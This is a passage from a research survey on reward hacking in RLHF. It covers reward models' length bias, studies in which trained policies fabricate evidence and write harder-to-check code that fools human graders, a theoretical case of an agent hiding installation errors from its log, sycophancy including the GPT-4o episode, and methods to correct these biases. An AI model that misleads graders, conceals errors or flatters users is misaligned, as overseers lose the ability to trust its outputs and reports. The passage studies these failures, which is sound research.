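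Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, updated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how much extra preference data helps. In their theory, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL allowed. Beyond some distance from the starting model, further optimisation achieves nothing unless the developer collects more data, and data help slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. The results fitted this pattern closely, both for best-of-n and for an approximation of the ideal policy. For the smallest reward models, log M without the square root fitted about as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

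The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed about a third of the labels. Random errors tend to cancel out as data accumulate, but a shared preference for length does not.

Neither study could detect such a bias, because both treat the gold model's scores as the truth. If the gold model gives longer explanations higher scores, its scores can keep rising while explanations get worse. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, and give the example of graders who choose an output that only appears to do what they wanted.

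### What an ensemble of reward models can fix

If one reward model has a flaw that others lack, combining their scores should make the flaw harder to exploit. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested such combinations, called ensembles. They trained a small language model, T5, from scratch five times with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each version, again with different seeds. For a given task and model size, all 25 predicted graders' choices about equally well.

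The reward models agreed much less when they had to choose among new outputs. When two models built on different versions of T5 each picked the best of 16 outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models built on the same version agreed more often.

Eisenstein and colleagues combined five reward models, for instance by taking the mean or median score. On a Reddit summarisation task, best-of-n with a single reward model beat the starting model 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. An ensemble built on one version of T5 reached 87.3%, and one built on five versions reached 90%. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes later ensembles that save computing power by sharing most of one network. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that such sharing could make the members' errors more alike.

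Combining the scores of several reward models in an ensemble does not remove an error that all of them make. Suppose one reward model out of five wrongly gives an off-topic explanation a score of 5 and the other four give it 0. The median is 0, so the error is removed. Now suppose all five models add points for each token, in amounts of 0.008, 0.009, 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012. The mean and the median are both 0.010 per token, so the ensemble rewards length as much as a typical member does. Subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from the mean, a more cautious rule that Eisenstein and colleagues also tried, still leaves about 0.0086 per token.

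Eisenstein and colleagues found that training against an ensemble of reward models doubled the length of Reddit summaries, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. On a task that rewarded helpful replies, the share of replies in a particular list format rose to about 50%. That format appeared in about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies in the data, so graders had shown no obvious preference for it. They suggest that training moved the policy toward outputs unlike those in the data, where every reward model made the same mistake.

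Evaluating the trained policies with PaLM 2 revealed more reward hacking than evaluating them with the larger reward model. The larger reward model had learned from the same preference data as the reward models used in training. PaLM 2 had not, and it probably revealed more reward hacking because it did not share those models' errors.

### Longer outputs without any grader

Some models write longer outputs after training even though no person grades them. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, with automatic rewards for accuracy and format. The model's responses grew longer as its performance improved (*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, 2025). Liu, Chen and colleagues argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that part of this growth may come from a flaw in the training objective, though many people took it as a sign that the model was learning to reason at greater length.

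GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several responses to each question and compares each one's reward with the group average. Responses above the average become more likely and those below it become less likely. However, GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length. Suppose two wrong responses both get a value of −1, and one has 100 tokens while the other has 1,000. Each token in the short response gets −0.01 and each token in the long one only −0.001, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct responses, training encourages short ones more.

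Liu and colleagues removed the division by length, along with another adjustment that gave some questions more weight than others. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics problems with each version of the objective, using a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Responses grew longer under both versions while the reward was improving, but under the original objective they kept growing after the improvement slowed. The corrected version prevented this and made wrong answers on the test questions much shorter. The objective itself therefore causes some of the growth, although some also accompanies better performance.

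Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked. One was trl, the library Singhal and colleagues used, so the training code may have caused some of the lengthening in that study. But it can't explain why the reward models gave longer outputs higher scores, because those models were trained separately from PPO.

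## Whether training on human approval teaches models to mislead graders

The claim that training on human approval can teach a model to make its wrong answers harder to detect is stronger than the claim that it makes explanations longer and more confident. An explanation can change in those ways without its errors becoming harder to find. The long explanation of why 2,047 is prime depends on a false rule about exponents, which a grader could look up. A model could instead defend the same answer by reporting that it had divided 2,047 by every prime up to 43 and found no factor. This explanation is short and describes the right method, but a grader repeating the divisions in order would not find the error until the ninth, which is by 23.

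A direct way to test whether training teaches models to mislead graders is to track the false positive rate, the share of incorrect outputs that a grader accepts as correct. If that rate rises during training, the model's remaining errors have become harder to catch, even if the model has also become more accurate.

### A test with human graders

The main evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). They argue that misleading people is harder than exploiting a reward model, because a policy in training receives the reward model's scores but never the judgements of the people who later evaluate it. Misleading people is also more harmful, since they can reject a bad output only if they recognise it as bad.

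One of the researchers' two tasks was reading comprehension. They took questions from QuALITY, a dataset whose passages average about 5,000 tokens, and kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one for each question. The policy, LLaMA-2 7B, had to choose an answer and argue for it. They trained it with PPO twice, once against a reward model fitted to people's judgements of such arguments and once against one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes.

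For programming, Wen and colleagues used APPS, a set of problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed them all. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they designed a reward to imitate the graders. Graders in a pilot study had written about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the policy earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward's correlation with graders' judgements was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between graders.

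Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the arguments, with three minutes for each, and ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The students could run the programs on their own tests. The readers could see the passage, but 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words, more than most people can read in three minutes. They had a reason to try, since they earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one.

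| | Reading, reward from judged arguments | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in outputs approved, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong judgements before and after training, % | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| False positive rate before and after training, % | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three setups, while false positive rates rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise. Their sampling implies about 100 such questions per setup. After the model was trained against the judged arguments, graders were wrong more than half the time.

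Graders put in at least as much effort with the trained models. Readers used the full three minutes in both cases, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Most graders made more errors on the trained models' outputs (71%, 76% and 90% in the three setups), although with only ten students the programming result is barely significant (p = 0.049).

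Wen and colleagues also trained policies with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. On the reading questions, these policies' arguments were generally unconvincing and often left graders unsure. PPO alone is therefore unlikely to have made the errors more persuasive.

### How the arguments and programs changed

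The model made up evidence before training too, but graders often found it irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained policy's made-up evidence was more convincing. When asked what redirecting funds towards open-access journals would do, the policy wrongly answered that publishers would have more money, and cited fake quotations about billions of dollars in benefits to the British and American economies. A grader accepted the answer and cited the statistics, although benefits to a whole economy are weak evidence of publishers' income even if the figures are real.

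Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which graders noticed easily. After training, it usually defended one answer throughout, and its reasoning errors were subtler.

The trained policy's incorrect programs had fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. Graders who couldn't follow a program relied on their own tests, which the program often passed. In one case, the trained policy's program passed every test the grader wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the grader's first one. The trained policy also made fewer errors of the kind graders looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Avoiding these errors is an improvement, but it left graders with fewer signs of other errors.

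"Mislead" here describes the effect on graders, whether or not the model intends it. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activations. It had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model deliberately trained to sabotage its work, but it did little better than chance on their own policy. This result is consistent with the policy having learned only a persuasive style, although one detector's failure is weak evidence about what a model represents internally.

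### What the reward model and the policy could not see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found two problems with the reading setups. First, the reward model scored each argument from only the question, the two options and the argument itself. Without the story, it could judge whether the argument was plausible but had almost no way to tell whether it was true. Every argument was therefore like the 400 pairs in the earlier example that no grader could check.

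Second, the code cut the stories given to the policy to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. GPT-4o classified 88.6% of the shortened training stories and 86.4% of the shortened validation stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. For most questions, the policy could do little except guess and argue well for its guess. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, their policies chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

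They then fixed the setup that used Arena votes. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, which required switching to Llama 3.1 8B because LLaMA-2 couldn't read text that long. They also had the policy reason before answering and revised the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to 50%.

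Another run kept the new model and instructions but again left out some stories and shortened others. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full stories accounts for most of the improvement. Accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so Chandna and colleagues say that reward hacking had already disappeared. Their claim is right under the narrower definition given earlier, but this run may still count as reward hacking under the broader one, because accuracy hardly improved. They had limited computing power and did not test the new model and the new instructions separately.

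### The original researchers' response

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They wanted to give a model flawed supervision and see whether it learned to mislead people. They never prompted it to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or rewarded deception directly. They left out the story to imitate graders who don't have time to check a long text. They added that shortened inputs are common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They accepted that people can disagree about where unintended deception begins.

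Their defence of the reward model is partly convincing, because graders often can't check sources and a reader with three minutes can check very little. But a reader with the passage can at least search it for a quotation, while a reward model without the passage can't penalise an invented one. Chandna and colleagues also point out that judges in the earlier studies cited as precedents had help, such as a debate between two models or a tool that verified quotations.

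The defence is weaker for the shortened stories given to the policy. Rushed graders are a realistic problem, but that doesn't justify keeping the model from reading the full text it has to answer questions about. Wen and colleagues also called their training pipeline standard without discussing either choice in the paper. An appendix table omits the story from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, so readers could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

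### What the re-examination leaves standing

The re-examination seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading on these reading questions. When the policy could find the right answer and the reward model could check it, training made the policy more accurate. The original increase of about 24 points is therefore a poor guide to what happens under those conditions.

The work of Chandna and colleagues does not overturn the finding that human graders accepted more wrong answers from the trained policies, even with the passage available. The researchers did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the repaired policy's remaining errors were more convincing than before.

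Higher accuracy doesn't settle whether training has taught a model to mislead graders. Suppose training raises accuracy from 50% to 72% but also raises the false positive rate from 47% to 70%. The share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted falls from 23.5% to 19.6%, which is a benefit, but graders are now much more likely to accept each remaining error.

The re-examination also fixed only one of the three setups. The programming setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged denser code. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

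The programming result has a different weakness. Wen and colleagues designed the reward to share a blind spot with the graders, so a policy that learned to pass easy tests was likely to fool people who wrote easy tests. The experiment is good evidence that a policy can mislead people by exploiting a blind spot they share with the reward, but it gives little indication of how often ordinary preference data would create this situation.

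*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers separate evidence that approval and misleading language can rise together. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of a model's responses the top rating, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. On a test of political neutrality, vague qualifiers rose by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, unverified claims by 4.2%, and paltering (misleading people with technically true statements) by 4.1%. These figures don't show whether graders became worse at spotting the model's errors.

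### Graders who see only part of the work

Graders often have incomplete information, and a reward model without access to the story is an extreme case. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF rewards when graders see only part of what a model did. For example, an agent may run hundreds of commands while the grader sees a short log and has to infer the rest.

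In their analysis, everything a policy does has a true value and an apparent value, which is what the grader would expect it to be worth from the visible part. The grader overestimates some work and underestimates other work. On average,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

RLHF maximises a policy's apparent value. If the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the one that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the other. The grader must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the extra overestimation deceptive inflation. They call it overjustification when a policy reduces underestimation at the expense of true value, for instance by putting effort into showing its work when that effort would have been more useful on the task.

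One of their examples is an agent that installs software. If a step fails, the agent can leave the error in the log or suppress it, and a suppressed error looks the same as a skipped step. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a skipped step 0, and a hidden failure −6 because the user will run into it later. A grader who sees no error in the log, and thinks there is a probability p that a failure was hidden, will give an average score of −6p. The agent therefore scores higher by hiding the error unless p is at least 5/6, or about 83%.

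Greater suspicion can cause the opposite problem. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on a long log that the grader would rather not read. Suppose a silent success is worth 10, a success with the long log 9, and a skipped step 0. A grader who thinks silence means success with probability q values it at 10q, so the long log earns more when q is below 0.9. Graders who doubt what they can't see can push a model towards longer output even if they dislike length. Unlike padding, this extra text is accurate and informative, but reading it takes more effort than the information is worth.

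Knowing how graders think does not always solve the problem. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so graders' choices can't reveal that they would object to the suppression. A grader who knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly would judge its average value correctly, but no real grader meets both conditions.

The theory shows which behaviour earns the most reward, but real training may fall well short of the policy that maximises it. Lang and colleagues assume that graders choose consistently with their beliefs, and they tested the examples with simulated graders in very simple environments.

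### Convincing agreement with false beliefs

Graders may also lack the knowledge to judge a text that they can read in full. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested this with 266 misconceptions, each stated by a user who asks for a comment. They compared corrections with sycophantic responses that argued convincingly that the user was right.

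The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but the sycophantic response still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions, which were the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true.

The 95% figure overstates the preference for agreement, because the sycophantic responses gave reasons and the bare corrections did not. The researchers also chose each sycophantic response as the best of 4,096 samples according to a related reward model, and apparently did not select the corrections this way. The experiment therefore compared polished falsehoods with ordinary corrections. This may resemble what graders would face from a capable model trained for approval.

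Crowd workers without internet access compared the sycophantic responses with the explained corrections. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no reason to feel flattered. They seem to have had trouble telling a convincing argument from a correct one.

Sharma and colleagues then prompted a model to be sycophantic and used best-of-n sampling to select from 4,096 of its responses. For the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model selected a sycophantic response about 75% of the time. An ideal selector, which chose a truthful response whenever one was available, selected a sycophantic one about 25% of the time. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model selected a sycophantic response even though a truthful one was available.

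But optimisation did not always increase sycophancy. Across all the misconceptions, using the Claude 2 reward model to select the sycophantic model's responses made them more truthful. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's opinion of a text and to repeat users' mistakes. Some sycophancy was present before that stage, so graders' preferences can't be its only source.

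Evidence from preference data is also mixed. Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response graders chose. However, no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and graders also favoured truthful responses.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked again at HH-RLHF and two other datasets, this time separating agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones. An AI grader judged how strongly each response supported the user. In HH-RLHF, the chosen response was more supportive than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less supportive in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

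Much of this preference was reasonable, because the gap was often largest where the user was right. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where graders slightly preferred the response that resisted the user. These results don't show that graders generally reward flattery. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a dataset full of valid claims could still teach a model to associate agreement with reward, even if graders meant to reward only agreement with the truth.

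### Approval from users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the new responses as overly supportive but disingenuous. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

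Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI said that this, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Users and paid graders rate responses under different conditions. A user typically rates a single response to their own message, without instructions about accuracy, and any flattery in the response is directed at them. Paid graders usually compare two responses to someone else's request and follow written guidelines. The GPT-4o episode is therefore better evidence about the risks of optimising for users' approval than about paid grading. It doesn't establish that paid grading is safer, because OpenAI did not specify in its explanation where the main reward signal came from.

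The episode also gives limited support to the claim that training makes errors harder to detect. Futurism reports that OpenAI had ignored warnings from expert testers about the model's behaviour, and users complained soon after the release. Many users could compare the new responses with earlier ones, which a grader judging a single pair cannot do.

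## Methods that correct the reward model or the training objective

A developer who finds that a reward model favours length or confidence can adjust the model's scores, change how it learns, change the policy's objective or change the preference pairs. Longer explanations are sometimes better and confident ones are sometimes right, so every correction has to separate the unwanted preference from a legitimate one. The methods differ mainly in how they try to do this.

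### Subtracting length from the score

The simplest correction takes a fixed amount off the score for every token:

corrected score = r(y) − λ × length(y)

where λ is the penalty per token. In the earlier example, the reward model added 0.01 to the score for every token, so a λ of 0.01 would remove the bias exactly. A λ of 0.02 would create an equal bias against length, and with β at 0.5 training would shorten the average explanation from 200 tokens to 150. The penalty therefore works only if the developer knows how large the bias is, and if the bias is the same at every length and for every question. A length penalty can also make training fail, as it did for Singhal and colleagues.

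Huang and colleagues (2025) use a method called post-hoc reward calibration, which estimates the length bias from the scores themselves. According to *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025), the method corrects a response's score by fitting a straight line to the scores of other responses of similar length. It treats the line's value at that response's length as the part of the score that comes from length, and subtracts it.

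This calibration assumes that responses of different lengths are equally good on average. Suppose a reward model has no length bias and gives one point for a correct explanation. If 40% of the 100-token explanations are correct and 70% of the 300-token ones are, their average scores are 0.4 and 0.7. The calibration attributes the difference to length and subtracts each average, so a correct short explanation ends up with 0.6 and a correct long one with 0.3.

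### Giving length its own model

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, try to stop the reward model from learning the bias in the first place. They train two models together on the same preference pairs. The main one has about 7 billion parameters. The other has only 560 million and learns at a higher rate, and the researchers add random noise to its input, so that it should pick up little except coarse patterns such as length. During training they combine the two as a product of experts:

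combined score ∝ main model's score × small model's score

If the small model already accounts for the graders' preference for long responses, the main model gains little by learning the same preference. After training, the researchers use only the main model.

The method reduced the bias but did not remove it. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 with one base model, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 with another. In one PPO experiment, outputs were 15% shorter than with an ordinary reward model but still 14% longer than before training. People preferred the new outputs to those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time, counting each tie as half a win, though Shen and colleagues say the number of comparisons was limited.

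The small model probably learned more than length. In one test it predicted about 67% of graders' choices, within a percentage point of the main model, but graders chose the longer response in only 58% of the test pairs that Zhao and colleagues drew from the same Anthropic data. The small model may have learned some signs of real quality, and training would then have done less to teach those to the main model.

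ODIN, a method from 2024, splits a reward model into two heads, one for length and one for quality. It measures how score relates to length with the Pearson correlation, which detects only linear relationships. A score that rises up to 150 tokens and then falls just as steeply can have zero correlation with length, even though length alone determines the score.

### Fitting the curve

Zhao and colleagues allow the relation to bend. They first train an ordinary reward model and let it acquire whatever length bias the data contain. A small network then receives only the length of each response, and learns to produce numbers that correlate as strongly as possible with the reward model's scores. Its output, r̂, is therefore an estimate of how the score varies with length. In the final stage, the reward model trains to minimise

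Bradley-Terry loss + |ρ(r, r̂)|

where ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the network's output. The first term keeps the reward model predicting graders' choices, and the second penalises it for following the curve. The two models take turns, eight training steps each, so that the curve stays up to date as the reward model changes.

The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. No fixed per-token penalty can correct a bias of this shape at every length. If the bias adds 0.01 points per token up to 100 tokens and nothing beyond that, a penalty of 0.01 per token is right for a 100-token explanation but subtracts 2 points too many from a 300-token one.

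Zhao and colleagues compared their method with a fixed penalty and with ODIN. The table gives their results for reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B. The third column shows how often the best of eight outputs beat the starting model's ordinary output, as judged by GPT-4 with AlpacaEval's length correction.

| | Accuracy, longer response chosen (%) | Accuracy, shorter response chosen (%) | Win rate, best of 8 (%) | Mean length, tokens |
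|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 80.7 | 56.9 | 68.3 | 148 |
| Fixed penalty | 79.8 | 59.0 | 69.2 | 144 |
| ODIN | 78.6 | 59.5 | 71.4 | 115 |
| Fitted curve | 73.6 | 65.7 | 72.6 | 125 |

The fitted curve made the reward model much less biased but barely changed its overall accuracy, which was 69.8% compared with 70.1%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would see no benefit. The small gain from the fixed penalty is weaker evidence about penalties in general, because Zhao and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves and a different coefficient might have done better.

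Their method also shares the weakness of post-hoc calibration. If correct explanations in the data tend to be longer, even an unbiased reward model's scores will rise with length. The network will learn that relationship, and the training will then push the reward model to undervalue those explanations. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may actually want some of the extra length.

### A length term in direct preference optimisation

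DPO, which skips the separate reward model, trains the policy to make each chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, by minimising

−log σ(β × [g(chosen) − g(rejected)])

where g(y) is the logarithm of P_policy(y)/P_start(y), and so measures how far training has raised the probability of y. Park and colleagues (2024) added a length term to this objective. The effect of such a term is easiest to see by subtracting λ × length from the reward and deriving the loss again, which gives

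−log σ(β × [g(chosen) − g(rejected)] + λ × [length(chosen) − length(rejected)])

The added term accounts for how much of the choice length already explains, so the policy only has to learn the rest. This is why the term has a plus sign, even though that may seem to favour long responses. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the chosen explanation is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one. The term is then 0.5, and before any training the formula gives the chosen explanation a 62% chance of being preferred. The strength of the first update is proportional to the remaining 38%, compared with 50% in ordinary DPO. If the chosen explanation is instead 50 tokens shorter, the first update is proportional to 62%, so the policy learns more from pairs in which the shorter explanation was chosen. Like the fixed penalty, this correction assumes that one value of λ suits every question.

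### Rewarding accurate confidence

A length correction can aim to make a reward model indifferent to length, but the model should favour confidence in correct answers and doubt in incorrect ones. Leng and colleagues (2025) attached confidence ratings from 0 to 10 to responses and found that reward models tend to favour high stated confidence.

A developer can correct this bias when training the reward model or the policy. For the reward model, the developer can add pairs that show the same response with a high and a low confidence rating, labeling the version with the high rating as better if graders chose the response and the version with the low rating as better if they rejected it. For the policy, the developer can reward a high confidence rating only when the response itself scores better than usual.

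Both corrections use graders' approval in place of correctness. In the 2,047 example, most graders chose the long, wrong explanation, so the first correction would teach the reward model that this explanation should sound even more certain.

When a developer can check the answer, a proper scoring rule avoids this problem, because stating the real probability of being right earns the best expected score. Damani and colleagues (2025) base rewards for language models on such rules. A standard example is the Brier score, which penalises a stated confidence q by (1 − q)² if the answer is right and by q² if it is wrong.

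Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on questions like the one in front of it. Its expected penalty is

0.6 × (1 − q)² + 0.4 × q²

Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the expected penalty is 0.24 if it states 60%, 0.33 if it states 90%, and 0.40 if it states 100%. Without squaring, the expected penalty would be 0.48 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%, so the model would do better by exaggerating.

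With the Brier penalty alone, a model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding one point for a correct answer removes this incentive. The expected reward is then p² − (q − p)², where p is the real chance of being right and q is the stated confidence. A model that states its confidence honestly earns p², which grows as the model gets more accurate. In the example, the model's expected reward is 0.36 if it is honest and 0.20 if it claims certainty.

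Such a reward calibrates the model's stated confidence, but the surrounding prose may contradict that number. It also scores only the answer, so it can't distinguish a valid proof from an argument that uses the false rule about exponents. The automatic checks described earlier have the same limitation.

### Adding pairs with a known difference

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method that creates preference pairs without a grader. A language model lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse, and Crome labels the better version as preferred.

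This method suits explanations because inserting an error is easier than finding one. A language model could take a valid proof that 127 is prime and replace the decisive step with the false rule about exponents. The developer would know which version is sound even if a grader did not notice the difference.

Rewriting usually changes length and style as well, so Crome also includes pairs that should tie. It takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question, where both are equally useless. With d as the difference between their scores, the loss for such a pair is

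−½ × [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the reward model gives both answers the same score, and rises to 0.84 when the scores differ by 1.1. Training on a tie therefore teaches the model to ignore the differences between the two answers, whereas the repair that Bharadwaj and colleagues tried could teach it to penalise them.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. The RewardBench scores with Gemma-2-9B and the Bradley-Terry loss were 79.1% for ordinary training, 83.5% for RRM and 85.5% for Crome. Crome's gain over RRM came mostly from questions about safety, and Crome did worse than RRM on the harder chat comparisons (65.8% against 69.2%). In a second test, the researchers altered responses without changing their meaning, for instance by paraphrasing them or adding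 irrelevant text. A version of Crome that directly compares two answers outperformed the other methods on 21 of the 23 kinds of alteration.

These results suggest that the ties help, but neither test isolates length or confidence. A reward model could also learn to ignore length only when both answers are off-topic, and still reward length when they are relevant.

### Giving less weight to suspicious pairs

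Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, keep the original preference pairs but change how much each one counts. Before training, simple rules produce plainer versions of each chosen response. The rules remove headings and bullet points, cut repetition, shorten text that is much longer than the rejected response, and replace confident phrases with neutral ones. During training, the method checks how much these edits change the reward model's score:

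s = average change in the winning margin + μ × share of edits that make the chosen response lose

weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

where μ sets the extra penalty for a reversal. Suppose the chosen explanation leads by 0.9, and its lead shrinks to 0.5 once the headings and confident phrases are gone. Then s is 0.4, and the pair counts for 0.6 of its usual weight. A pair whose lead survives the edits keeps nearly all its weight, even if the chosen response is long and well formatted.

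Liu and colleagues found that the check can help or hurt depending on when it is done. With Qwen3-4B, ordinary training scored 69.0% on RM-Bench, another test of reward models. Recalculating the weights throughout training raised the score to 73.1%, while calculating them once, before training, lowered it to 66.4%. Before training, the reward model hasn't learned which features to rely on, so the check can't identify the pairs that will mislead it.

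Most of the improvement was on the hard part of the benchmark, where surface features are least helpful. Accuracy there rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, still no better than guessing between two responses. Liu and colleagues also trained on the edited responses as additional pairs, which lowered the overall score slightly. Their rules can delete useful content along with the decoration, which does less harm in a diagnostic check than in a training example.

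### Replacing graders' choices for explanations

In *RLearner-LLM*, Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026) train a model without graders' choices. The model explains the answers to multiple-choice questions in biology, medicine and law, and writes several candidate explanations for each question. One automatic score estimates whether an explanation implies the correct answer, and another, from a language model, rates its quality. The researchers combine the two scores, pair candidates whose combined scores clearly differ, and train the model on these pairs with DPO.

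They tested three base models in five subject areas. The trained models' explanations implied the correct answer more strongly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and subject. This is limited evidence of improvement, because the evaluation used the same kind of score that had selected the training pairs. On one set of biology questions, Qwen3-8B started at 0.196 and fell to about 0.14 when the researchers trained it with either score alone, and to 0.182 when they trained it with both.

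The approach removes graders' habits from the training pairs, but implying the right answer is a weak test of an explanation, because the false rule about exponents implies that 127 is prime as firmly as a valid proof does. Bao and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini preferred a wordier, untrained version of the model to the trained one 69% of the time. They attribute this to the AI grader's bias towards verbosity, although some of the shorter explanations may have been worse.

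### Newer reward models that penalise verbosity

Developers have used some of these ideas, particularly more careful selection of preference data, to build recent reward models. *One Bias After Another* measured how length affects the scores that five open reward models give. One is an older model built on DeBERTa. The other four, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and one from AllenAI, are near the top of a public ranking.

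The test used grade-school mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 8B attempted each problem 100 times, which produced a correct and an incorrect solution of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same model then expanded the correct solution with more explanation and detail, to an average of 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is the original or the expanded version. In the table, the figures after each arrow show the effect of a repair described below.

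| Reward model | Concise correct solution preferred (%) | Verbose correct solution preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

Before the repair, the DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it usually scored the correct one higher when that solution was much longer. All four newer models had the opposite bias. Making a correct solution more verbose lowered their accuracy by 7.5 to 25 percentage points, so they sometimes scored a wrong answer above a verbose correct one.

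The paper suggests that developers overcorrected when they tried to remove the preference for length from the training data. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't compare the same reward model with and without such a correction. Some of the verbose rewrites may also contain new mistakes, since a fairly small model wrote them.

The newer models still tend to give longer responses higher scores on RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. This is compatible with the mathematics test if longer responses on RewardBench 2 usually contain more useful material, while the rewritten solutions in the mathematics test mostly contain padding. But a developer who looked at the correlations would penalise length more, whereas one who looked at the mathematics test would penalise it less.

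### Removing a direction from the reward model

The repair in *One Bias After Another* works inside the reward model and requires no retraining. Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the response as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers collect these lists for verbose and concise correct solutions, average each group, and subtract one average from the other:

p = normalise(mean of h for verbose solutions − mean of h for concise solutions)

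The result is a direction that separates verbose from concise text, which the paper calls a probe. To correct a score, they remove the part of h that lies along it:

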